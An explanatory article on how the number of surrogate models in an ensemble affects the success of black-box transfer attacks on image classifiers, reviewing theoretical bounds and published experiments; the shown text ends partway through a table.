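# How the number of surrogate models affects the success of black-box adversarial attacks

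## Transfer attacks and what adding a surrogate means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph, with each pixel changed too little for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a set of ordinary photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled every one an ostrich.

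Anyone who has a model's weights can compute such an alteration directly, which is called a white-box attack. The owners of most commercial models keep the weights private, so the attacker has to craft the image on other models, called surrogates, and hope that it also fools the hidden model, called the target. This is a transfer attack, a kind of black-box attack, meaning one that doesn't use the target's internals. An attacker may use one surrogate or many, and the number attacked together is the ensemble size, N. Researchers broadly agree that adding a second and a third surrogate helps, but they disagree about whether adding a thirtieth or a sixtieth does. This matters somewhat in practice, because anyone can download dozens of capable image models for free.

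### Why an image made for one model fools another

Adversarial images made for one network can fool another, which is surprising because the exact pattern of tiny changes would seem to depend on accidents of a network's training. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits, giving each network the images they had made to fool the others. Images made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never fooled it. Some images still transferred when the two networks had been trained on separate halves of the data.

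The most persuasive explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image collections contain patterns that predict the right label very well, but that people cannot see and a small change can reverse. Any two models trained on similar data will pick up many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them misleads both. To test this, they altered every training image so that an ordinary classifier misclassified it, then relabelled the image with that wrong class, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule that made every visible feature misleading, yet a new network trained on the collection still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly on a ten-class task. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on such a set. The designs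 that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes another mechanism for transfer, based on how networks represent features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and changing one also changes others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In small synthetic networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the overlaps became more alike.

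Transfer success depends heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target, as expected if shared features carry the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%. Attacks often transfer well between closely related models, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, two sizes of one design (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025). For detectors of faked faces, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared backbone (the main network on which a detector builds) mattered more under one attack, while shared pretraining and data mattered more under another.

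The argument for using several surrogates is that a perturbation crafted on one network mixes features that many networks share with quirks of that network alone, and averaging over networks cancels the quirks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows this visually, with perturbations that each looked like noise taking on the shape of a frog once averaged. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares crafting an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as generalisation to unseen cases. On that analogy, N is a sample size, so we would expect large gains from the first few surrogates and smaller gains from later ones.

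### Attacks that query the target

In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need to query the target before submitting the finished image. In the other black-box attacks, the attacker submits an image, reads the target's output, adjusts the image and submits it again. Score-based attacks use the target's confidence in each label, while decision-based attacks use only the label.

Query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), but they need many queries, and providers often cap the number. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that forcing one chosen label usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the target returns only labels. The two approaches can also be combined. In the same paper, starting one query attack from a perturbation crafted on a surrogate cut its average from 10,522 queries to 2,350 against a standard research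 classifier. In such hybrids, feedback from the target can make up for a poor ensemble, so the effect of N, the number of surrogates, is clearest in attacks that send no queries.

### The objective, and one step of an attack

With N surrogates f₁ to f_N, an original image x₀ and a chosen wrong label y, the attacker looks for the image x that solves

minimise (1/N) · [L(f₁(x), y) + … + L(f_N(x), y)], subject to |x − x₀| ≤ ε at every pixel.

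L is the loss, a number that falls as a surrogate grows more confident in the label y. The perturbation budget ε caps how much each colour value in the image can change. These values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 levels. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this average as a stand-in for the attacker's real objective, the expected loss over all models, including the hidden one. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer instead maximises the average loss on the true label.

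Dong and colleagues supplied the standard way of solving the problem, the momentum attack. In its simplest form one iteration runs as follows.

1. Feed the current image to each surrogate and compute the gradient of its loss: for every colour value, how much the loss would rise if that value rose a little.
2. Average the N gradients.
3. Rescale the average and add it to a running total of the averages from earlier iterations. The total is the momentum.
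4. Look only at the sign of the total at each colour value, and move the value one small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range.

Suppose one colour value is 120 in the first iteration, with ε at 8 levels and a step of 2. Three surrogates return gradients of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. The average is about +0.07, so the attack lowers the value to 118. If a fourth surrogate returns a gradient of −0.4, the average drops to −0.05 and the attack raises the value to 122. Mechanically, adding a surrogate only adds one more term to the average at each of the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224-by-224 image. The step uses only the sign of the average, so the value moves by the same amount whether the gradients all point the same way or nearly cancel out.

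Momentum matters because repeated steps tend to overfit the surrogate. Dong and colleagues crafted images on the classifier Inception v3 and tested them on its successor, Inception v4. Images made with a single large step fooled Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for ten small steps and 48.8% for ten small steps with momentum. Success also depends on whether the attack averages the surrogates' raw class scores or their losses. In one test with three surrogates, averaging the scores before computing a single loss gave 87.9%, against 81.9% for averaging the losses. Two studies with the same number of surrogates can therefore differ by several percentage points even if they use the same models.

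### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

Suppose an attacker uses eight surrogates to perturb twenty dog photographs, to try to make the target label them "cat". The target labels six of them "cat", thirteen as something else wrong, and one correctly as "dog". Targeted success is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and untargeted success is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Both rates come from the same images, target and N.

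The gap between untargeted and targeted success can be wider in real experiments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (a different team from the 2024 one, despite the names), found untargeted transfer easy and targeted transfer almost absent until they attacked an ensemble. With six surrogates, Dong and colleagues' untargeted attacks succeeded against normally trained targets 81% to 90% of the time, and their targeted attacks 17% to 22%, although the targeted attacks had three times the budget. With four surrogates, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, report success rates against Swin of 65.3% for an untargeted attack with ten iterations and 0.9% for a targeted attack with 300. Readers can therefore learn very little about the effect of N from a success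 rate unless they know whether the attack was targeted.

The choice of images also affects the measured success rate. Dong and colleagues used only photographs that all their models classified correctly, while Wang and colleagues count every adversarial image that the target misclassifies. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one hardened model shows success rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% under three attacks whose strength against other targets differs greatly. That model probably misclassifies about 40% of the unmodified images, so a curve of its success rates against the number of surrogates would start near 40% even without an effective attack.

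Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so there is no label to check. Liu et al. (2024) instead had GPT-4 read the target model's description of the image and decide whether it mentioned the intended object. A stricter measure also excluded cases where the description mentioned noise or poor quality. The looser measure was about ten points higher at ε = 8/255.

### Public models, and what N counts

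The surrogates come mostly from public libraries. Torchvision is the computer-vision library of the PyTorch programming framework, and timm (PyTorch Image Models) is a collection started by Ross Wightman. Both provide image classifiers with their trained weights, as step 1 requires. OpenCLIP provides trained CLIP encoders, which are networks that learn to match images with captions.

The 2024 Liu team drew 64 classifiers from Torchvision and timm. They span 26 architecture families, but five families make up nearly half the pool: eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets, five ResNets and five vision transformers. All but two of the 64 had ordinary training on the same dataset, ImageNet-1K. The team's twelve CLIP encoders are no more varied. Eleven are vision transformers, and seven were trained on one dataset, LAION-2B. N counts sets of weights, regardless of how different they are. Because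 shared design and shared data strongly affect transfer, adding the sixth EfficientNet cannot help as much as adding the first.

Nor do all studies count the same thing. There are at least three quantities that someone might report as the number of surrogates:

- **Models per step:** the surrogates whose gradients enter each update. This is the N of the objective above, and it sets the computing cost of an iteration.
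- **Models per run:** all the surrogates that the attack touches between the first iteration and the last.
- **Models available:** the model pool from which the attacker could choose.

In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the first two counts are equal because every surrogate is used in every step. They differ in LGV, a method described by Wang and colleagues, which continues training one network to produce several versions and then attacks them one after another in random order. Such an attack may use dozens of models in a run but only one per step. Ghost Networks imitates many networks by randomly disturbing the inside of a single one. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, this fooled a vision transformer 18.2% of the time, against 32.2% for a plain average over four separately trained networks. They attribute the weakness of such imitations to a lack of variety. Imitated surrogates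 take little computation to produce, but counting them as equivalent to separately trained ones would be a mistake.

The size of the model pool affects how far one can trust a point on a curve. Liu et al. (2024) picked models at random for each ensemble size N from 1 to 64, and found that results at small N varied widely with the pick. At N = 64, the only possible ensemble is the whole pool, so one cannot tell from this experiment how much the result would change with a different set of 64 models.

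### Reading a curve with N on a logarithmic axis

Graphs of attack success against the number of surrogates, N, usually space 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 equally, so each step to the right doubles the ensemble. A straight line on such a graph, the log-linear fit that Liu et al. (2024) proposed, means that every doubling adds the same number of percentage points. Each additional surrogate therefore adds less as the ensemble grows.

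For example, a hypothetical attack might have a success rate of 20% at N = 1 and gain five percentage points with each doubling of N, reaching 50% at N = 64. The second surrogate adds five points, while the last 32 together add another five, or about 0.16 points each. On an ordinary axis, the success rate would rise steeply and then look almost flat, which a reader might mistake for saturation, the range in which further surrogates add little or nothing. On a logarithmic axis, the same results form a straight line, and saturation shows as a bend away from it.

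A bend can also appear because success rates cannot exceed 100%, and an easy attack reaches that limit early. The 2024 Liu team cut the budget to 2/255 in their untargeted test because, with a larger one, success would have quickly reached 100% and stayed there. Small bends may also be sampling noise. The team's main experiments used 100 photographs, and a success rate near 50% on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, as much as a doubling adds in the invented example.

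## What theory predicts about the return on each extra surrogate

Dong and colleagues compare surrogates to training data. Statisticians know how quickly a trained model's error on new cases approaches its error on the training cases as the data grow, and much the same formulas apply when models take the place of data. With N surrogates, the guaranteed limit on the attacker's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the shortfall's typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/N. At either rate, an extra surrogate eventually adds almost nothing.

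### Surrogates as training data

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, worked out the comparison for object detectors, the networks that find people and cars in a picture. Their attacker designs a single patch that should disrupt detection in any picture. They start from a standard result about ordinary training. Suppose someone picks a model by minimising its average loss on N examples. With probability 1 − σ, the model's expected loss on new examples is at most

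average training loss + √[(log c + log(1/σ)) / N],

where c measures how complex the family of possible models is. Huang and colleagues then swap the roles, so that the patch takes the place of the model and the detectors join the pictures as data. The gap between the patch's performance on the surrogates and on unseen detectors should then shrink as √(log c / N). Four times as many surrogates would halve it.

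This is an argument by analogy, and Huang and colleagues did not test it by adding detectors. They thought it would be too hard to obtain several detectors for one task, so they used one and randomly disturbed its layers to imitate others. Their N also combines pictures and models, although results from a thousand pictures on one detector don't predict how a second detector would respond.

### A bound on the transferability error

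Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a proof for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a high loss on the true label, in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. Let L(x) be the expected loss of image x over the whole population of models, and L_N(x) its average loss over the N surrogates. The ideal image x\* maximises L within the perturbation budget, but the attacker can only find x̂, which maximises L_N. The transferability error is L(x\*) − L(x̂), the loss the attacker forgoes by seeing only N models.

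The proof begins with a simple observation. Since x̂ is the best image for the surrogates, L_N(x̂) is at least as large as L_N(x\*), and adding that difference to the error can only increase it. Rearranged, this gives

L(x\*) − L(x̂) ≤ [L(x\*) − L_N(x\*)] + [L_N(x̂) − L(x̂)].

Each bracket compares the population and the surrogates on a single image, so the error is at most twice the largest such difference over all allowed images.

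To limit that discrepancy, Yao and colleagues use a quantity called Rademacher complexity, R_N, which measures how easily an image can overfit the surrogates. Give each surrogate a plus or a minus at random, then look for one image that has a high loss on the plus models and a low loss on the minus models. If such an image exists for most random assignments, then success on the surrogates is weak evidence of success elsewhere. For fully connected networks, R_N is at most a constant divided by √N, and the constant grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights. A further term allows for an unlucky draw of surrogates. If the surrogates are independent, the whole bound is

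error ≤ 4R_N + 6β · √[ln(4√2/δ) / N],

where β is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

With δ at 5% and N at 64, the term for an unlucky draw alone is about 1.6β. The loss lies between 0 and β, so the error can never exceed β, but this term doesn't drop below β until N reaches 171. At realistic ensemble sizes, the bound is therefore weaker than the limit we already had. It is also only an upper limit, so the true error may fall much faster than 1/√N.

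The bound is more useful for showing how dependence between surrogates matters. Yao and colleagues do not assume that surrogates are independent, since people usually train them for similar tasks. Their general formula includes a penalty that grows as the surrogates' weights become more interdependent. In a worked case, a core group of surrogates dominates the attack. If the core grows more slowly than the ensemble, for instance as ln N, the bound still shrinks to zero. If the core is a constant share of the ensemble, the bound levels off above zero, however many surrogates the attacker adds. That level has no practical meaning because it depends on the number of possible settings of a network's weights, which is extremely large.

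### From 1/√N to 1/N

Liu and colleagues, the 2024 team that assembled 64 classifiers, asked where the crafted image typically ends up when N is large. Their attack is targeted, so here the attacker wants a low loss. The image x\* minimises the expected loss L, and x̂ minimises the surrogates' average loss L_N. The derivation takes four steps.

1. At x\* the gradient of L is zero, because x\* is a minimum. At x̂ the gradient of L_N is zero for the same reason.
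2. The gradient of L_N at x\* is not quite zero. It is the average of N surrogate gradients that scatter around zero, so by the central limit theorem its typical size is proportional to 1/√N.
3. Near a minimum, the gradient changes in proportion to the distance moved. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the proportion. To cancel the leftover gradient from step 2, x̂ has to lie about H⁻¹ times that gradient away from x\*, so this distance also shrinks as 1/√N.
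4. Close to the bottom of a smooth valley, height grows with the square of the distance from the lowest point. The excess loss, L(x̂) − L(x\*), therefore shrinks as the square of 1/√N, which is 1/N.

If C is the covariance matrix of the surrogates' gradients at x\*, the expected excess loss is tr(H⁻¹C)/(2N), where tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about the sign of an exponent in this result. The appendix has the sign that follows from the steps above.)

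For example, suppose an image has a single colour value x, and surrogate i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², which is lowest at aᵢ. The aᵢ scatter around the ideal value of 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and the attacker's best guess is their average. With one surrogate, the guess is typically off by 4 levels and the excess loss averages 8. With four surrogates, the typical error falls to 2 levels and the average excess loss to 2. With 64, the error is half a level and the excess loss is 0.125.

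### Why these rates mean a plateau

As N grows, the excess loss goes to zero, but the loss itself falls only to L(x\*), the lowest expected loss that any image within the budget ε can reach. L(x\*) depends on ε and on how much the models have in common, but not on N.

In the one-colour example, the first doubling of N removes 4 units of excess loss, the second removes 2 and the third removes 1. Under a log-linear fit, every doubling would add the same amount. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time at N = 1 and has a ceiling of 60%, and its shortfall from that ceiling shrinks as 1/N. It reaches 40% with two surrogates, 50% with four, 55% with eight and 59.4% with 64. The earlier log-linear attack also starts at 20% and reaches only 35% with eight surrogates, but its success rate is still rising by the same amount with each doubling at 64.

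However, the theorem is about loss, and predicting success rates from it requires a further assumption. Close to the floor, a small drop in loss should bring a roughly proportional rise in success, so the gap between success and its limit should also shrink as 1/N. Further from the floor, the success curve could have many shapes, including a stretch that looks straight on a logarithmic axis. A straight line between 1 and 64 surrogates therefore wouldn't refute the theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to extend the line beyond 64.

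Liu and colleagues concede most of this, calling their theorems "a sign of convergence" that is not directly related to what they measured. They also describe the measured loss as falling exponentially with N. Exponential decay towards a floor would level off even sooner than 1/N decay.

### The limit on each pixel

The derivation sets the gradient to zero at both minima, which is correct only if the perturbation budget doesn't constrain them. If the loss would keep falling beyond the budget, the best allowed image is at the budget's limit, and the gradient there is not zero.

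Adversarial examples tend to sit at the limit of the allowed change. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that a standard white-box attack, run until it converges, mostly ends at vertices of the allowed region, where every colour value has moved up or down by the full ε. This result was for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and results on ImageNet were similar. *GreedyPixel* (2025) found that 1,000 images from a stronger white-box attack also often used the whole permitted change. Neither analysis covers large ensembles, but the fixed-size steps of the momentum attack also push values towards the limit.

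*Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi and Ruan, 2016) is the standard theoretical treatment of such problems and includes an algorithm that identifies which limits are binding after a finite number of samples. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) explains that curvature enters the resulting formula only along directions in which the solution can still move. At a vertex there are no such directions, so the crafted image equals the ideal one as soon as the surrogates' average has the right sign at every colour value, and further surrogates don't improve it.

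*Asymptotic normality and optimality in nonsmooth stochastic approximation* (2023) lists the conditions for this theory. The problematic one here is strict complementarity, which requires that the expected loss would clearly keep falling if a colour value at its limit could go further. Among roughly 150,000 colour values, there will surely be some at their limit for which going further would barely change the expected loss.

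If the models' gradients at a colour value have a standard deviation five times their mean, the average of four surrogates has the wrong sign about 34% of the time. This falls to about 21% with 16 surrogates, about 5% with 64, and below 0.1% with 256. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) proves more generally that, for linear objectives, the error from coordinates with a clear sign decays exponentially with the sample size N, while the worst-case error from undecided coordinates decays only as 1/√N.

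Which rate applies depends on how many colour values have a mean gradient close to zero. If the mean gradients are spread smoothly through zero, the share of values whose sign is still in doubt shrinks as 1/√N. The loss from each wrong sign among those values also shrinks as 1/√N, so the total loss falls as 1/N. The published proof therefore fails under the pixel limit, but the rate may well still hold, and the plateau remains in every case.

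### A predicted loss of 1,176

For the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, Liu and colleagues simplify the result by setting the gradient covariance C equal to the Hessian H. The trace of H⁻¹C is then D, the number of colour values in the image, and the predicted excess loss is D/(2N). With D = 150,528 and N = 64 surrogates, the predicted excess is about 1,176.

The same paper gives the usual range of the measured losses as 0 to 10. An attacker would need more than 7,500 surrogates to bring the predicted excess down to 10, so the formula can't be describing the experiment.

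One culprit is the step that equates C with H. In statistics, the two are equal for a model that matches its data, because the labels then occur with exactly the probabilities that the model gives them. Write p for the probability of label y, g for the gradient of the loss −ln p, and ∇² for a matrix of second derivatives. For any single model,

∇²(−ln p) = g·gᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

When we average over random labels, weighting each by its probability p, the last term becomes the sum of ∇²p over all labels. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average Hessian equals the covariance.

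In a transfer attack, the label stays fixed and the randomness comes from the choice of model. The average of (∇²p)/p over models need not be zero, so the equality fails in general. Suppose half of the surrogates give the target label log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), of b + x and the other half b − x, where x is the change to a single colour value. By symmetry, the best x is zero. If every surrogate gives the target label a probability of 90% there, the gradients are −0.1 and +0.1, so C is 0.01. The curvature H is p(1−p), or 0.09, which is nine times as large as C. If every surrogate instead gives the label a probability of 10%, C is 0.81 and H is still 0.09, so C is nine times as large as H. The simplified formula can therefore err in either direction, and in this example it overstates the excess loss when the attack works well.

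The same problem arises in research on training. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) gives a counterexample, estimating an average, in which C does not approach H even with unlimited data. The earlier example of an image with one colour value is equivalent to this one, with C equal to 16 and H equal to 1. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) examines the use of gradient covariance in place of curvature in regressions whose assumptions don't match their data, where the textbook identity no longer applies.

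Without the simplification, the formula contains the trace of H⁻¹C, which acts as an effective number of dimensions. For the excess loss at N = 64 to be no more than 10, the trace would have to be at most 1,280, less than 1% of D. That could be true if the models disagree along relatively few directions. Alternatively, 64 surrogates may be too few for the formula to apply.

### More colour values than models can pin down

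There is good reason to suspect that 64 surrogates are too few. Step 3 of the derivation inverts the Hessian, which is possible only if the loss curves in every direction. In a classifier built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the class scores are piecewise linear in the pixels, so with 1,000 classes the cross-entropy loss curves in at most 999 directions at any point. The average loss of 64 such classifiers curves in at most 63,936 directions, fewer than half of the 150,528 available, so its Hessian has no inverse. Many of the 64 classifiers use smoother units, so the exact count doesn't apply to them, but the example shows how far N = 64 can be from "N goes to infinity".

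The derivation also needs a single minimum. Liu and colleagues simply assume that x̂ converges to x\*. The loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, usually has many local minima, and two ensembles may lead an attack to different ones. Real attacks also don't find x̂. The main experiments stop after 40 iterations, whether or not the attack has converged. The error from stopping early doesn't have to shrink as N grows, and it can get worse through gradient conflict, in which surrogates pull the image in opposing directions. An attack may therefore plateau well above the floor L(x\*), and a better algorithm could lower the plateau without adding surrogates.

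### Correlated surrogates and their effective number

N surrogates are not N independent draws, though the analysis so far has treated them that way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers, all pretrained on ImageNet, don't strictly satisfy the independence assumption.

A textbook formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each surrogate's gradient contains noise of variance v, and the noise of any two surrogates has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then v(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N, compared with v/N for independent surrogates. The ensemble averages out noise only as well as a smaller independent one would, and the size of that smaller ensemble is the effective number of surrogates:

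effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. For example, a modest hypothetical correlation of 0.1 gives a limit of 10. The table uses the formula to show the excess loss as a percentage of its value at N = 1.

| N | Effective number (ρ = 0.1) | Excess loss, independent | Excess loss, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 25% | 32.5% |
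| 20 | 6.9 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 64 | 8.8 | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| No limit | 10 | 0% | 10% |

Correlation only slightly reduces the benefit of the first four surrogates. Going from 20 to 64 more than triples the computation in each iteration but adds the equivalent of only about two independent models. Where the curve flattens depends strongly on the correlation, ρ. If ρ were 0.01, 64 surrogates would count as about 39 independent models, and success might still be rising noticeably. If ρ were 0.3, they would count as about 3.2, only about one more than the 2.1 that four surrogates provide. Theory doesn't determine the value of ρ, so it can't establish whether a pool of dozens of models has reached saturation.

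Assuming the same correlation between every pair of models is also too simple, because models cluster by architecture family. If the correlation is 0.5 within a family and 0.1 between families, eight surrogates from one family count as about 1.8 independent models, while eight from eight different families count as about 4.7.

Correlation between surrogates doesn't always hurt transfer, though. Attacks transfer because models share features, so a quirk common to all the surrogates is harmful only if the target lacks it. In that case, averaging over the pool won't remove it. The main theorem of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the surrogates and target are drawn from the same distribution, and an extension assumes that they all belong to one broad class of accurate models. This is reasonable when the target is another ImageNet classifier, but it is a much stronger assumption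 when the target is a commercial system trained on private data. Against such a system, the same 64 classifiers may be equivalent to far fewer independent surrogates.

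## Experiments with two to ten surrogates

The formulas predict that the first few surrogates bring most of the benefit, even when the models are correlated. The best-known experiments tested this range, using two to six surrogates. The gains were large, but they depended so much on which models the researchers added and how they combined them that it is hard to say how much came from the number of surrogates alone.

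### How small ensembles became the norm

Targeted attacks rarely transferred until 2016, when Liu and colleagues began the practice of attacking several networks together. They used five public convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted attacks hardly needed an ensemble, since images crafted on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. However, the attacks typically changed colour values by about 23 levels, which is more than most later studies allow for any single value.

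Dong and colleagues then showed that ensembles also help untargeted attacks under a tighter budget. With one surrogate, their momentum attack fooled other ordinary networks between 35.6% and 69.8% of the time, depending on the pairing. With three surrogates, it reached 87.9%, at least 18 points higher than with any single surrogate. The single-surrogate attack fooled adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, only 7.8% to 26.1% of the time.

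The method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Later researchers kept using the contest's 1,000 images and often used ensembles about the size of the winning entry's, partly because larger ones take more computation.

### Eight ensembles of two to four surrogates

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack called AdaEA with eight ensembles on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. AdaEA changes plain averaging in two ways. It gives more weight to a surrogate if a step along that surrogate's gradient also raises the other surrogates' losses, and it ignores parts of the image where the gradients conflict strongly.

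Three of the surrogates were convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Inception v3 and BiT-50), which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other three were small vision transformers (ViT-T, DeiT-T and Swin-T), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The targets were three larger networks of each kind. The table shows average untargeted success, first for plain averaging and then for AdaEA.

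| N | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inception v3, DeiT-T | 9.5% / 22.3% | 6.6% / 30.1% |
| 3 | ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T | 26.5% / 31.0% | 12.5% / 18.6% |
| 3 | Inception v3, ViT-T, Swin-T | 15.4% / 25.6% | 30.2% / 48.0% |
| 3 | ResNet-18, Inception v3, BiT-50 | 50.9% / 56.8% | 10.8% / 13.6% |
| 3 | ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 36.7% / 36.5% | 69.8% / 72.7% |
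| 4 | ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 31.6% / 42.9% | 24.4% / 51.0% |
| 4 | ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 43.8% / 49.7% | 54.5% / 72.8% |
| 4 | ResNet-18, Inception v3, BiT-50, ViT-T | 57.3% / 63.8% | 22.5% / 30.6% |

The first four-surrogate ensemble adds ResNet-18 and ViT-T to the pair in the first row. This addition raised AdaEA's success by about 21 points on both kinds of target, and raised plain averaging's by 22 points on convolutional targets and 18 on transformers. The paper's conclusion that going from two surrogates to four adds around 20 points rests on these results.

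Chen and colleagues also conclude that adding convolutional networks doesn't raise success on transformers. They compare three ensembles that combine one transformer with one, two or three convolutional networks. AdaEA's success rates on transformer targets were 30.1%, 18.6% and 30.6%, respectively. However, the first ensemble uses DeiT-T as its transformer, while the other two use ViT-T. Under plain averaging, success rose steadily across the same three ensembles, from 6.6% to 12.5% to 22.5%.

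Comparing ensembles that differ by one added model is fairer. Adding the convolutional BiT-50 to ResNet-18, Inception v3 and ViT-T raised success on transformers by 10 points under plain averaging and 12 under AdaEA. Adding the convolutional ResNet-18 to three transformers lowered success on transformers by 15 points under plain averaging and left it unchanged under AdaEA. A convolutional surrogate can therefore help or hurt against transformers, probably because ResNet-18 reduced the influence of surrogates that already matched the targets well, whereas BiT-50 joined an ensemble that was weak against them.

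Some of the gains are larger because the added surrogate belongs to the same model family as the target. When BiT-50 joined the ensemble, the success rate of plain averaging rose from 13.2% to 72.9% on the larger BiT-101, but by only 18 and 15 percentage points on the other two convolutional targets. Attacks also transferred better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. Attacks built on three transformers succeeded against convolutional targets 36.7% of the time, while those built on three convolutional networks succeeded against transformers only 10.8% of the time.

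### Mixing ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used six surrogates. Four were ordinary ResNets, and the other two, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called XCiT-S12, were adversarially trained. The first version of the paper tested 24 targets, eight of them adversarially trained, and a later version added seven other defences, for a total of 31.

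Their own method, the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), starts from an approximation. Let pᵢ be the minimum of surrogate i's loss that lies closest to the image x, and let Hᵢ be the curvature there. The loss at x is then roughly

L(fᵢ(pᵢ), y) + ½(x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ).

The second term is small if the loss is flat around the minimum or if x is close to the minimum. CWA searches for an image where both conditions hold for every surrogate. Each iteration begins with a small step that increases the loss, to avoid settling in a narrow minimum. For each surrogate in turn, the attack then rescales the gradient to a fixed length and moves the image slightly along it. The total movement sets the direction of the actual step.

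The later version also reports results with the four ResNets alone, which help show what the two adversarially trained surrogates contributed. Adding them made little difference under the ordinary momentum attack, where average success against the eight adversarially trained targets rose from 34.8% to 37.2%. Much of that success may come from mistakes that these targets also make on unaltered images. Under CWA, average success rose from 36.7% to 75.1%. The four-surrogate and six-surrogate figures come from different versions of the paper, so the two-point difference under the momentum attack may mean nothing, but a change in set-up is unlikely to explain the 38-point rise under CWA.

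Chen and colleagues argue that in a plain ensemble the ordinary ResNets outweigh the adversarially trained models. CWA prevents this by rescaling the gradients, so that a surrogate with weak gradients moves the image as far as one with strong gradients. Part of the gain came from two targets that were larger versions of the surrogate XCiT-S12, but success also rose from 46.6% to 89.6% against ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer. Adding the same two surrogates barely helped the plain ensemble, so their benefit depended on how the attack combined the gradients.

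The paper's test on object detectors gives a similar result at N = 2. The attack creates a patch to stop detectors from finding people, and success is measured by how far it lowers mean average precision, a score for detection quality. On six detectors not used to make the patch, the score averaged 54.9 for a patch made on YOLOv3 and 41.1 for one made on YOLOv5. Averaging the two detectors' losses lowered it to 37.4, so adding a second surrogate reduced the score by 17.5 points compared with YOLOv3 alone and by 3.7 compared with YOLOv5 alone. Using CWA on the same pair reduced the score to 12.4.

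The study also measured the cosine similarity between models' gradients under the momentum attack, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It averaged 0.024 between surrogates and targets, and 0.185 among the six surrogates. The second figure probably includes each model's perfect similarity to itself, and would be about 0.02 without it. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the gradients of their five networks were at right angles to one another. If the noise in the surrogates' gradients had a correlation of 0.02, the effective number of surrogates could reach 50, so adding surrogates well beyond N = 6 could still help. This estimate is rough because cosine similarity mixes shared noise with the shared signal that makes attacks transfer, and an average hides closely related pairs.

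### Four surrogates in the 2026 benchmark

Using four surrogates is still a standard test. In a February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared ensemble attacks that used convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3), with ε = 16/255. The table compares their plain ensemble attack, which uses momentum, with the same attack on ResNet-50 alone.

| Target | ResNet-50 alone | Four surrogates |
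|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | a surrogate itself |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | a surrogate itself |
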